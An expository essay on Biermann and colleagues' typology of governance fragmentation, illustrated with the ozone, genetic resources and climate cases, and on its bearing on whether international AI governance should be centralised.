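# Synergistic, cooperative and conflictive fragmentation: Biermann and colleagues' typology and its use in AI governance

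## How to classify a governance system by its degree of fragmentation

Global governance is rule-making for problems that cross borders, and states rarely assign each problem to a single organisation. Climate change, forests, fisheries and patents each fall under several treaties, agencies and private schemes, which different groups of countries and companies set up at different times. Scholars of international law and politics call this fragmentation. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) proposed a way to judge how fragmented a particular system is, distinguishing three types of fragmentation: synergistic, cooperative and conflictive. They drew their material from environmental politics. In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the article when they asked whether AI should have one central international institution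 or many.

Most research before 2009 had dealt either with global governance as a whole or with single institutions. Scholars had only just begun to study the systems in between, and disagreed about them. Some who drew up plans for a future climate agreement praised a diversity of institutions, while others wanted one integrated system. Biermann and colleagues thought that political science had no framework for comparing fragmented systems with one another, and so no good way to test which side was right.

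### The basic concepts

An issue area is a bounded subject of world politics, such as ozone depletion, climate change or biological diversity. It is narrower than a policy domain, such as the environment, which contains all three. In the political scientist Stephen Krasner's standard definition, a regime consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in an issue area.

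A governance architecture is the whole system of public and private institutions that are valid or active in one issue area. It is larger than a regime and usually includes several of them, along with organisations and looser arrangements. The term does not imply deliberate design, and most architectures grow piecemeal from uncoordinated decisions. Fragmentation is the degree to which an architecture consists of distinct parts that are not fully linked.

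The related term "regime complex" causes some confusion. Orsini (2023), in *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance*, traces it from a loose 2004 definition to a tighter one from 2013, which describes a network of three or more regimes that deal with a common subject, overlap in membership and interact in ways that people recognise as potentially problematic. A regime complex is thus an identifiable set of regimes, while fragmentation is a quality that governance architectures have to different degrees. This makes fragmentation better suited to comparison, as Biermann, van Driel and colleagues argue in *Governance Fragmentation*, a 2020 literature review.

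Because fragmentation is relative, no architecture is wholly free of it. Biermann and colleagues describe the opposite as a "universal" architecture, in which all the countries that matter in an issue area would be subject to the same regulatory framework, take part in the same decision-making procedures and agree on a core set of commitments. They could find no clear example. Even the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had 193 parties when they wrote, lacked the United States and Somalia. The other end of the scale is anarchy without any institutions, which would not be an architecture at all.

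Biermann and colleagues also treat fragmentation as a value-free concept. They assume neither an original order that has since broken up nor a general trend towards order. In ordinary English, however, a fragment is a piece broken off a whole, so "fragmentation" readily suggests a loss and a one-way process, as Pankakoski and Vihma point out in *Fragmentation in International Law and Global Governance* (2017). In *The Institutional Fragmentation of Global Environmental Governance* (2013), Zelli and van Asselt, who also co-wrote the 2009 article, concede that some readers may infer a preference for a central institution, which they disclaim. A type therefore describes an architecture only at a given date. The architecture can move from one type to another, in either direction, and whether a given type does harm is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

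### The criteria and the types

Biermann and colleagues classify fragmentation by three criteria. Institutional integration is how closely the institutions are tied together and how much their decision-making overlaps. Norm conflict is whether an actor can follow one institution's core principles without violating another's. Actor constellations are which institutions different actors, especially the major countries, support.

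| Criterion | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional integration | One core institution, with the others closely integrated | Core institutions, with others loosely integrated | Different, largely unrelated institutions |
| Norm conflicts | Core norms are integrated | Core norms do not conflict | Core norms conflict |
| Actor constellations | All relevant actors support the same institutions | Some actors stay outside the main institutions but keep cooperating | Major actors support different institutions |

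The article's text adds a requirement for synergistic fragmentation that the table leaves out. Besides including almost all countries, the core institution must have general principles that are effective, and detailed enough to regulate what happens in the arrangements around it. A treaty that every country has signed but that contains no specific commitments would not qualify.

There is no step-by-step method in the article, but its treatment of climate change implies one:

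1. Fix the issue area and state its limits.
2. List the institutions active in it, private as well as public, and regional or bilateral as well as global.
3. Assess integration, norms and actors separately, with evidence for each.
4. Name the type that best fits the architecture as a whole.
5. Report the elements that belong to other types.

The fifth step is easy to skip, but it provides most of the information. The three types are ideal types without sharp boundaries, and Biermann and colleagues expect them to coexist within one architecture.

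### Ozone, plant genetic resources and climate

The treaties on the ozone layer are the model of synergistic fragmentation. Governments agreed on a framework in the 1985 Vienna Convention and on controls for ozone-depleting substances in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. By 2009 they had added four amendments, from London (1990), Copenhagen (1992), Montreal (1997) and Beijing (1999), each of which brought new substances under control. Only the states that ratify an amendment are bound by it and take part in decisions under it. Since not every government had ratified every amendment, the memberships roughly formed five concentric circles, with the Montreal Protocol as the widest.

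The ozone system is fragmented because states with different obligations sit in different decision-making groups. But the convention and the protocol govern all the amendments in every important aspect, so the system is closely integrated and its core norms are the same throughout. No significant institution deals with ozone outside this framework, so the major actors have no rival institution to support.

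Governments added another circle to the ozone treaties when they adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025). Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify it in August 2026, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). The amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that do little to the ozone layer but warm the climate. It is still nested within the ozone treaties, but it extends their subject to climate change. Analysts of either the ozone or the climate architecture therefore have to decide where to put it, since it belongs to the first by its institutions and to the second by its purpose.

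Plant genetic resources are the conflictive case. Two regimes with different principles regulate who may use the genetic material of plants, for instance to breed a crop or develop a drug, and who shares in the benefits. The Convention on Biological Diversity rests on states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) aims to strengthen and harmonise intellectual property. Governments negotiated the two partly in parallel, amid intense conflict between developing and industrialised countries. The resulting rules on this issue in the biodiversity convention were abstract and imprecise, and the United States did not ratify the convention.

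The two sides then competed through new treaties. Some bilateral agreements on prospecting for biological material endorse the biodiversity convention. Other bilateral agreements, between the United States or the European Union and developing countries, contain intellectual property provisions that go beyond TRIPS. Further negotiations opened in the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization. The evidence on every criterion indicates conflictive fragmentation, because the procedures are separate, the core norms conflict, and each side has a coalition that advances the conflict.

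Coalitions matter more here than membership lists. The biodiversity convention had 193 parties in January 2014 (Richerzhagen, *The Nagoya Protocol*, 2014), and most WTO members are among them. A count of members would show two large, overlapping groups but not the division between coalitions.

Climate governance in 2009 is harder to classify because it had elements of all three types. Its core looked synergistic. Almost all nations had ratified the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, whose ultimate objective is to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. The convention also contains a precautionary approach and the principle that countries have common but differentiated responsibilities, and it had a sizeable secretariat. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol shared these principles.

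The links around that core were looser. Kyoto's emission limits applied only to industrialised countries, and the United States, one of the largest emitters, was a party to the convention but not to the protocol. The two treaties also had separate negotiations on the future. The gap between them gave governments and companies room for forum shopping, which means choosing, leaving or creating institutions to suit their interests. Many other schemes had developed outside the UN. The European Union had started its emissions trading scheme in 2005 and connected it to the convention's transaction log in 2008. The International Carbon Action Partnership, which brought together governments with carbon markets, had no formal link to the convention. There were also technology partnerships, US state laws, and private bodies such as the Carbon Disclosure Project.

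There were also signs of conflict. The 2005 Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate departed from key features of the UN regime, notably the distinction between industrialised and developing countries, and offered its members an alternative to legally binding commitments. In 2007 the United States launched the Major Economies Process, a forum of 17 large economies, and during that year's UN climate conference in Bali the European Union threatened to boycott its next session. Biermann and colleagues stress that such initiatives were deliberate, since their founders knew the UN regime well and created them because of it.

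Even so, Biermann and colleagues classify the whole system as cooperative. They do not explain how they weighed the parts, though their evidence suggests some reasons. Most of the outside initiatives acknowledged the UN process, the Asia-Pacific Partnership was not comparable to the UN regime in money or membership, and the United States stayed in the convention despite resisting Kyoto. But the United States was also backing other forums at the time, and a stricter reader could have placed it in the table under "major actors support different institutions". The cooperative classification holds only if the United States is treated as an outsider that kept cooperating.

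### Where classification goes wrong

The wider the issue area, the more fragmented its governance will look, so the analyst's choice of boundary can by itself determine the classification. When Biermann and colleagues wrote, more than 700 multilateral environmental agreements were in force, most of which had evolved independently. Zelli and van Asselt picture climate governance as an onion, with institutions devoted mainly to climate in the inner layers and institutions from other domains further out. Each added layer brings in bodies with other purposes. A comparison between two architectures therefore means little unless the analyst defines both issue areas about equally broadly.

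In October 2010 the parties to the biodiversity convention adopted the Nagoya Protocol, which sets rules on access to genetic resources and the sharing of benefits. Richerzhagen applied the typology and judged the relationship between the convention and the protocol to be cooperative or even synergistic. The protocol supports the convention's objectives, the two share a secretariat and funding channels, and their meetings take place together.

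Richerzhagen was mainly assessing the link between a treaty and its own protocol, whereas the 2009 verdict of conflictive fragmentation concerned the link between that treaty and TRIPS, so the two findings do not necessarily contradict each other. The conflict between the treaty and TRIPS remained unresolved. Developing countries had wanted patent applicants to disclose where their genetic material came from, and some had proposed writing this into TRIPS. User countries such as Canada and Australia refused, and the protocol contains no such requirement.

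Richerzhagen doubted even the narrower verdict. The European Union, Brazil and Japan prepared the final draft in the last two days and included elements the parties had not negotiated before, and some countries felt under great pressure to accept it. By January 2014 only 29 countries had ratified the protocol. If far fewer countries joined the protocol than the convention, conflicts might arise as they had over Kyoto. The 2020 review by Biermann, van Driel and colleagues includes little of this hesitation and cites the protocol as one of the rare examples of synergistic fragmentation.

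Vague language can also make a governance system look more integrated than it is. Fernández-Blanco and colleagues applied the typology to forests in 2019 by comparing the policy goals and instruments of the many institutions involved. According to *The performance of global forest governance* (Arts, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2024), they found synergy where the institutions' wording was vague, especially on sustainability, which served as an empty formula. Conflict increased as the goals, instruments and implementing actors became more concrete. For example, everyone could endorse sustainability but not the same role for civil society in achieving it. One study of one field cannot show that the pattern is general, and Arts and colleagues leave open whether forests, with their huge variety of ecological and social conditions, are a single issue area. Still, the finding is a reason to treat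 shared words in a preamble as weak evidence that core norms are integrated. The analyst should compare what each institution requires, of whom, and by what means.

Some of the difficulty in classifying a system comes from the definitions. In the text of the 2009 article, cooperative fragmentation has three conditions: loosely integrated institutions, an ambiguous relationship between their norms, and a core institution that lacks some important countries. The article joins these conditions with "and/or". If all three must hold, the type is fairly narrow, but if one is enough, almost any architecture that falls short of synergy qualifies. Conflictive fragmentation requires all of its conditions to hold, so mixed cases will tend to be classified as cooperative.

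The table also differs slightly from the prose, because it describes the norms in cooperative fragmentation as ones that "do not conflict" rather than as ambiguously related. Two institutions might share a secretariat and meet jointly while their core norms contradict each other. By the table, this pair fits none of the three types. It is not conflictive, because the institutions are well connected, and it is neither cooperative nor synergistic, because the norms conflict. Among later users of the typology, Richerzhagen lists the conditions for the cooperative type as if all of them applied, and Arts and colleagues call the type "neutral", which drops the idea of cooperation.

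The typology also has no rule for weighing criteria that point to different labels. That may be acceptable for a conceptual tool, but two careful analysts can agree on every fact and still choose different labels. Analysts can address this by publishing their rating on each criterion along with the label. For climate governance in 2009, the ratings would be roughly that integration was close at the core and loose around it, norms were mostly compatible with some open departures, and actors were united in the convention but divided over Kyoto. A reader who gives more weight to American policy can then see exactly where they disagree.

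Most studies of fragmentation are qualitative, and Biermann, van Driel and colleagues found very few attempts to quantify it or compare its degree across governance architectures. Researchers can count the links between institutions where data exist, but a count does not show the quality of those links, including whether the institutions' norms conflict.

Change over time is even harder to capture. In *Competition and Diversification in Institutional Proliferation*, Renckens and Elliott (2022) argue that existing frameworks often fail to handle sequence, interactions between institutions and the diversity of actors all at once. They propose mapping which actors take on which governance functions, and when, across the sub-areas of a field as these evolve. When they applied this approach to sustainable finance, they found that growth in the number of institutions more often reflected diversification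 than competition. Such growth alone is therefore poor evidence that an architecture is moving towards the conflictive type.

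## How to judge whether fragmentation helps or harms

Biermann and colleagues sort the arguments for and against a more integrated architecture by asking how fragmentation affects four things: how fast states reach agreements, how ambitious the rules are, who takes part, and how fair the system is. These effects are connected. For example, a small club may agree quickly because it has left out the countries that would object.

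### Speed

A few countries can often negotiate a treaty and bring it into force faster than 190 can. Several climate policy scholars recommended small-group agreements for this reason. David Victor proposed a club of a few nations that would negotiate and review packages of climate policies. Daniel Bodansky wanted the United States to build a varied portfolio of agreements, partly so that moderate developing countries could bargain without obstruction from hard-line ones.

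Biermann and colleagues reply that such an agreement suits its members, but nothing guarantees that anyone else will join. It may even weaken the incentive for outsiders to act. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which the mostly rich countries of the OECD negotiated fairly quickly. Two years after its adoption, only ten developing countries had ratified it. Consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, a major group of ozone-depleting chemicals, appeared to be rising fastest in 13 developing countries, of which only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined. China and India agreed to ratify only after substantial changes to the treaty's basic structure.

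A quick start can leave the hardest bargaining for later. But small starts do not always fail, since the ozone treaty became the model case of synergistic fragmentation. In a theoretical model from *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a small initial coalition can also grow large over time. Biermann and colleagues think starting small is riskier for climate change, because developing countries contributed little to ozone depletion at first but much more to climate change from the outset. The risk therefore depends on how much damage outsiders can do before they join.

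### Ambition

Small groups may also agree on more demanding rules. Some prefer "narrow-but-deep" agreements, which require a lot of a few countries, to "broad-but-shallow" ones, which require little of everyone. Two governments can trade concessions, such as access to technology, that neither would grant to a large group. Different rules in different places may also encourage innovation, if the most effective rules then spread.

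However, economic modelling studies that compared hypothetical climate regimes found that the more fragmented the regime, the more it costs to stabilise greenhouse gases at low levels. When fewer countries take part, each must make deeper cuts, and each additional cut costs more than the one before. Suppose all countries are identical and the cost of a country's cuts rises with the square of their size. If half the countries drop out and the global target stays the same, each remaining country must cut twice as much, which costs it four times as much, so the total cost doubles. In models of emissions trading, a single global market also performed best. Formal links between regional markets were a fallback, and indirect links through credits that all the markets accept were less likely to produce an effective response.

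The cost comparison assumes that the climate target has already been set. Advocates of narrow-but-deep agreements doubt that a universal treaty would adopt a demanding target, and the models cannot be used to test whether it would.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the supposed trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They split depth into separate design features and examined how each affected the number of ratifications. Specific obligations reduced ratification, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Provisions for financial or technical assistance increased it substantially, and procedures for settling disputes also helped. A treaty with wide participation can therefore still be deep in some respects. But the trade-off held for specific obligations, which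 a treaty on emission cuts needs most. The data also cover only concluded treaties, and the hardest problems may never reach that stage.

### Participation and equity

A loose network of institutions, many of them partly private, can make it easier for companies to help write rules and to afford to follow them. It can also reach sectors that a universal treaty has missed. The Kyoto Protocol required no emission cuts from aviation, but the European Union brought aviation into its emissions trading scheme.

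Companies could choose the weakest obligations on offer and start a race to the bottom. Trouble could also arise in the WTO if one coalition of its members adopted binding emission limits while another relied on voluntary pledges, because this would affect competition between their industries. Biermann and colleagues concede that the race to the bottom has only limited empirical support in current environmental policy, though they expect the pressure to grow as climate rules become more expensive. They can therefore point to an actual benefit for participation, but the harm they describe is mostly a forecast.

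Wider access does not always bring influence, however. *Governing in Complexity* (Schmidtke and Hofmann, 2026) brings together 15 case studies from five issue areas. On migration, it reports that an unusually wide range of states, civil society groups and international organisations joined the negotiations on the Global Compact, but the final decisions came from smaller venues where only a few well-resourced participants could stay involved.

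Fragmentation can also make governance more or less fair. Separate agreements can suit the circumstances of particular regions, and some lawyers expect governments to comply better with rules designed for those circumstances. But small negotiations favour large countries. In universal negotiations, smaller countries can bargain as a bloc, as developing countries do in the Group of 77 and China, and trade concessions across several topics. Biermann and colleagues note that the Asia-Pacific Partnership and two similar technology initiatives included leading developing countries but none of the least developed, so their investment plans did not reflect the immediate interests of many of the countries that climate change affects most.

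That evidence concerns membership and agendas and does not measure what the excluded countries lost. According to later research that Biermann, van Driel and colleagues reviewed, powerful states also used small forums to promote voluntary commitments, an approach that the UN climate convention later adopted. Decisions made in a club can therefore affect countries outside it.

### The 2009 verdict and its remedies

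Biermann and colleagues found no convincing arguments for conflictive fragmentation, which on balance appears to do more harm than good. They think cooperative fragmentation may bring both significant drawbacks and benefits, and synergistic fragmentation might often be a realistic second best to a universal architecture.

The evidence for these judgements is uneven. Most of it comes from climate governance, which Biermann and colleagues classify as cooperative, and some from ozone, their synergistic case. Plant genetic resources, their main conflictive case, play no part in the four tests. The verdict on conflictive fragmentation therefore depends largely on reasoning about what happens when major powers support contradictory rules. That reasoning is plausible, since investors in Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, which issues credits for emission-cutting projects in developing countries,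 stressed that they needed clear signals of long-term commitment to one stable process.

The missing case might have complicated the verdict, though. The biodiversity convention gave developing countries a legal basis for asserting rights over their genetic resources, and some of them might have preferred a conflict between the convention and TRIPS to having TRIPS alone. The article also does not systematically compare how well architectures of each type perform. Biermann and colleagues call for such studies, including outside environmental policy.

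Their remedies would move climate governance towards the synergistic type:

- Governments should negotiate topics such as deforestation, technology transfer and capacity building in only one forum each.
- Clubs such as the Asia-Pacific Partnership should admit the least developed countries and small island states of their region, and tie themselves formally to the UN process.
- The UN climate regime should coordinate more closely with the WTO.

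Efforts to coordinate can also leave countries out. When trade ministers first met during a UN climate conference, in 2007, only a few countries took part, and none was African.

### Why the literature remained divided

A further decade of research did not settle whether fragmentation helps or harms. For their 2020 review, Biermann, van Driel and colleagues searched the Scopus database for social science articles from 2009 to 2018 with "fragmentation" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 6,831 and, after scanning the abstracts, kept the 242 that dealt with governance fragmentation at the global or transnational level. They then removed those in which fragmentation was only background, and added books, chapters and a few policy papers.

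Biermann and colleagues describe the literature on consequences as "fundamentally divided". One reason is that scholars study systems with different degrees of fragmentation, so praise for loosely linked climate forums and complaints about contradictory rules can both be correct. Scholars' values also contribute to the division. Many ask whether a central or a dispersed system is preferable, and *Institutional Fragmentation*, a 2015 encyclopedia entry, suggests that mixing analysis with preference in this way may have held back theory.

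Scholars can also judge the same events by different standards. After the global financial crisis, the Group of 20 large economies became a forum for emergency plans. David Held and Kevin Young, whose work the review covers, stress that its agreements did not last. The group had no administration or powers of enforcement, so it passed its plans to institutions in which all countries participate, and those institutions often reduced the plans to modest reforms. Schmidtke and Hofmann, however, count the crisis response as a success because the Group of 20 and two bodies for financial regulation had clear roles and reacted swiftly.

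### Division of labour and polycentric governance

Zürn and Faude (2013), in *On Fragmentation, Differentiation, and Coordination*, see specialised institutions as a normal feature of modern politics and argue that harm comes from a lack of coordination between them, not from their number. They distinguish institutions that do similar work in different regions, those that form a hierarchy (such as a convention and its protocols), and those that divide the work by function (such as economic and environmental bodies).

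Zürn and Faude's view is closer to Biermann and colleagues' 2009 conclusion than it first appears, because synergistic fragmentation is already a well-coordinated division of labour. In practice, though, Zürn and Faude give less reason to merge institutions. But coordination works best when institutions interfere with each other by accident. In the dispute over plant genetic resources, the two sides wanted different rules, and better communication between secretariats would not have changed that.

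Defenders of polycentric governance see many independent centres of decision-making as an advantage. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) cites field studies and experiments in which many small and medium-sized groups cooperated without an outside authority to impose and enforce rules. She uses this evidence to dispute the standard theory of collective action, which predicts that nobody will cut emissions voluntarily without such an authority. Many climate measures also have local benefits, such as lower energy bills or cleaner air, so households, cities and states have reasons to act before a global treaty exists.

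Some of Ostrom's evidence comes from policing. In comparisons of American cities, Ostrom's team never found a large police department that provided direct services to citizens better than smaller departments in the same metropolitan area. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, departments rarely duplicated one another's services to the same people. These findings are weak evidence about world politics, however, because American police departments operate under common courts and higher levels of government.

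The climate evidence was weaker. By 2010 the mayors of 1,026 American cities had joined an agreement to cut emissions, but joining didn't show that they had cut them. Ostrom also credits the European Union's trading scheme with substantial reductions, citing a 2% fall in carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2005. Trading began only in 2005, so it can explain little of that fall.

Ostrom acknowledges that in polycentric systems emitters can move to places with looser rules, policies can be inconsistent, some actors will leave the effort to others, and participants can game the rules. But participants can game a central treaty too. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, some refrigerant producers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product gas, as from selling the refrigerants.

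Ostrom considers a global treaty a necessary part of the long-term solution, so she and Biermann and colleagues disagree mostly about what to do in the meantime. Supporting many centres of governance does not mean supporting contradictory core norms. How well systems with many centres work over decades remains uncertain, since most studies give only a brief snapshot of performance, according to *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, 2023).

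### Fragmentation as a cause or a symptom

People who assess the costs and benefits of fragmentation usually treat it as a cause of good or bad results. Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that fragmentation is only partly an accidental by-product of forces such as globalisation, and that powerful states also promote it to preserve their dominance at a time when open hierarchy looks illegitimate.

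They describe three ways this works. Narrow institutions make it harder for weaker states to build coalitions across issues. Overlapping authority and unclear boundaries make it harder for international legal bodies to reintegrate the system. Because the result looks unplanned, powerful states avoid responsibility for its failings. Benvenisti later applied the argument to the negotiations over two large trade agreements, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership and the Trans-Pacific Partnership, calling fragmentation a "divide and conquer" strategy.

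If this is right, fragmentation and weak rules may both result from the interests of powerful states. Analysts who find that fragmented architectures perform worse could then overestimate the benefits of integration. The United States backed other climate forums partly because it rejected Kyoto, and merging the forums would not have removed its objections. A merger might have moved the dispute inside the UN, or produced a central treaty too vague to bind anyone. Opening clubs to poorer countries would likewise leave the members' interests unchanged if exclusion was part of the clubs' purpose.

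Fragmentation can be a symptom of inequality and still do harm, because, as Benvenisti and Downs argue, it helps to maintain the inequality that produced it. Not all fragmentation is deliberate. Biermann, van Driel and colleagues report research on path dependence, in which governments keep adding small institutions because replacing large ones is harder. An analyst who proposes integration should therefore ask why the institutions are separate, and whether the major states would accept a common institution on terms that still solve the problem.

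*The complex effects of regime complexity*, a 2025 article in the European Journal of International Relations, supports this emphasis on motives. It argues that the effects of overlapping institutions depend on why actors turn overlaps into open conflicts over norms. Schmidtke and Hofmann conclude that results reflect both the structure of the institutions and the political alignment of powerful states. Governance was most robust where institutions had a recognisable centre and the major states agreed on the main goals, as in climate governance under the Paris Agreement. It was weaker in migration, where there is no central organisation and states disagree deeply.

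The two factors are hard to separate in these cases, because states that agree are also more likely to build a central institution and respect it. Trade offers a partial test. It has a central organisation, the WTO, but when the Doha Round of negotiations stalled, states turned increasingly to agreements among smaller groups. These agreements kept rule-making going but also created divergent standards and weakened the basis for collective enforcement.

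## How to weigh one central AI institution against many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked to the history of trade, environmental and security agreements for guidance on AI. They followed Biermann and colleagues' 2009 article in defining fragmentation as a patchwork of international organisations and institutions that focus on one issue area but differ in scope, membership and often rules. They also took from it evidence that overlapping environmental treaties had led to turf wars, inefficiencies and contradictory policies, but they did not adopt its three types of fragmentation.

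### Centralisation and the typology

Centralisation is the degree to which a single umbrella body has authority over the governance of an issue. Cihon and colleagues treat it as a spectrum, with trade near the centralised end and the environment much further from it. This spectrum measures where authority lies, while the 2009 typology measures how closely institutions are connected, whether their core norms conflict and which actors support them.

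An architecture can therefore be both centralised and fragmented. The ozone treaties, the typology's model case of synergistic fragmentation, are both, because their core has authority over everything around it. A scale from centralised to decentralised also cannot distinguish a loose but friendly network from two hostile camps, since both are decentralised.

Scholars also disagree about whether AI is a single subject, since it covers many technologies with different risks. Cihon and colleagues reply that the environment and energy are also hard to define, yet many countries have ministries for them. That reply is weaker at the international level, where, by their own account, environmental governance is decentralised. Their better answer is that a central body could be limited to some linked issues, such as high-risk military uses, or to a shared input such as large-scale computing power.

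### Power and efficiency favour centralisation

A central institution concentrates authority, which gives it more influence over states and other organisations. The main example is the WTO. Environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures, or even discussing them, because they feared conflict with its rules. This "chilling effect" is evidence of the WTO's power, but it also held back environmental treaties. A central AI institution might similarly hold back rules on privacy or labour.

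Without a common authority, policy in one area can work against policy in another. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to replace ozone-depleting chemicals, although HFCs warm the climate. The parties dealt with this through the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which Cihon and colleagues misdate to 2015.

The HFC case supports centralisation less than it first appears to, because the ozone system was already highly centralised. The clash arose between two issue areas, ozone and climate, and only a body with authority over both could have prevented it. The parties to the ozone treaties slowly fixed the problem themselves by amending their protocol.

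The other argument for a central body is that it would cost less. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements have produced "treaty congestion", in which governments pay to attend many meetings, report to many bodies and fund secretariats that duplicate each other's work. Poorer states and civil society groups find this hardest to afford. In AI, each organisation also has to compete for scarce machine learning experts. Cihon and colleagues worry that if civil society cannot keep up, companies will supply the expertise with nobody to check them. They give no figures for these costs, so how much a merger would save is unclear.

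### Slowness and the price of membership count against it

Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol and another eight to bring it into force. In trade, 19 countries negotiating in 1947 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, took 8 months to agree on a 26% tariff cut. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Negotiating time had grown more than elevenfold, while the number of parties had grown less than sevenfold.

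These figures are evidence that large negotiations are slow, but they do not isolate the effect of centralisation. The 1947 talks also took place in a single forum, and the Uruguay Round covered new subjects, including the intellectual property rules in TRIPS. Still, a central body meant to include every country will need large negotiations. Negotiations over AI will tend to take even longer because a few states have far more at stake than the others and governments know less about the technology than companies do.

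A central institution may also be brittle, unable to adapt once it exists. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform its participation and rule-making in the 1990s. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, and critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. But powerful actors have the resources to lobby in every forum of a fragmented system. The larger worry is that a prominent AI institution might fail publicly and discredit better proposals, or survive without achieving much and block them.

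In their summary, Cihon and colleagues list both slowness and brittleness as drawbacks of centralisation. Slowness is the stronger objection, because they say elsewhere that brittleness depends far more on design, since founders can include sunset clauses, periodic renegotiation or a modular structure.

The remaining objection to a central institution is that attracting more members can require weaker rules. Negotiators gave the 2015 Paris Agreement few legal obligations so that the United States could join by executive approval, without a vote in the Senate. This weakened the demands on every party, and the United States later withdrew. The states that lead in AI are among those most likely to resist global rules, so a strong central body might lose them, while a weak one might achieve little.

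Separate agreements would let such states accept some rules and refuse others. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal for separate treaties on testing autonomous weapons, liability for them and limits on their use. They also cite the claim that the Asia-Pacific Partnership helped climate governance by securing voluntary commitments from countries that Kyoto did not bind. Biermann and colleagues, however, had seen the same initiative as a sign of conflict.

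The trade-off may be less severe than this suggests. If Bernauer and colleagues' findings on environmental treaties apply to AI, a central body might monitor its members closely without losing many of them, as long as it also offered them something in return.

### Forum shopping and coordination depend on design

Forum shopping has both weakened and strengthened international rules. Developed countries resisted efforts to deal with intellectual property in the UN Conference on Trade and Development. They pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Forum shopping strengthened the rules on landmines when campaigners and some governments went outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, and obtained a ban on anti-personnel mines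 through the Ottawa Treaty.

Success usually depends on power, and the United States has led most of the successful moves. In an early AI example, Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, the United States blocked it in the G7, and negotiations moved to the OECD.

A single institution can reduce conflicting mandates, but separate institutions may also coordinate by adjusting to each other. For example, several organisations have acted on greenhouse gases within their own fields, often because the parties to the UN climate convention asked them to. The GATT and many regional, bilateral and sectoral trade treaties came together in the WTO, though this took decades, with much forum shopping and inaction.

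Both examples had a core institution, the climate convention and the GATT respectively, around which others could organise. Cihon and colleagues describe no equivalent for AI in 2020. They were unsure whether AI bodies would organise themselves or conflict, but noted that rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI, so the bodies could not easily ignore each other.

### The recommendations and the monitoring scheme

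Cihon and colleagues recommend that governments judge a central institution by its exact design, because a good one that covered a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, while a bad one could become "a fate worse than fragmentation". Since fragmentation will probably persist for now, they also recommend monitoring whether the existing institutions are organising themselves or are inadequate. They suggest that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN's Chief Executives Board do this, using methods such as expert surveys, analysis of the networks between institutions, and software that compares the institutions' documents.

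| Theme | What to monitor | Closest 2009 criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Whether institutions' principles, rules and other outputs contradict each other | Norm conflict |
| Coordination | Whether institutions take steps to complement each other | Institutional integration |
| Catalyst | Whether institutions organise themselves to fill gaps in governance | None |

The catalyst question adds to the 2009 criteria, which describe how existing institutions relate to each other and so could miss a problem that none of them covers. But the scheme has no counterpart to the actor constellations criterion, so it leaves out which institutions the major powers support. It also sets no threshold at which conflict would justify centralisation.

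*Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), by Cihon, Maas and Kemp, applies the same trade-offs to the possible development of high-level machine intelligence and keeps both recommendations. Their conference paper defines such intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These machines could change the risks so quickly that an older institution's mandate no longer covered them, which is a reason not to fix a structure too early. But one strong forum may still be desirable because forum shopping could delay urgent rules.

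### What the 2020 argument loses without the types

Cihon and colleagues weigh centralisation against fragmentation in general, whereas Biermann and colleagues judge each type of fragmentation separately and are clearly negative only about the conflictive type.

Sorting the cases in the 2020 argument by type of fragmentation removes some of its ambivalence. In trade and climate, where there was a core institution and most norms were compatible, institutions adjusted to each other. In the dispute over intellectual property, two coalitions wanted different rules, and the stronger one used the extra forums to win. Whether fragmented institutions will organise themselves therefore depends partly on the type of fragmentation, which an analyst can assess before anyone designs a central body.

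The typology also shows that there are options between one central institution and many separate ones. Cihon and colleagues think the best solution might be a modular framework organisation, possibly with "critical mass" agreements that only some states join. This is close to synergistic fragmentation, of which the ozone treaties are an existing example.

A central body might do little about conflictive fragmentation, where the need looks greatest. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying problem may be geopolitical. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO all had American support, and their strength may simply have reflected American power. States with a technological lead have mostly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, and a new institution would not by itself change their interests.

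### Autonomous weapons: did another forum help?

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2020, talks on them in an expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were moving slowly, and frustrated campaigners threatened to take the issue to another forum, as they had with landmines. Cihon and colleagues thought that changing forums might speed up progress but might also lead to agreements that were weak or not implemented.

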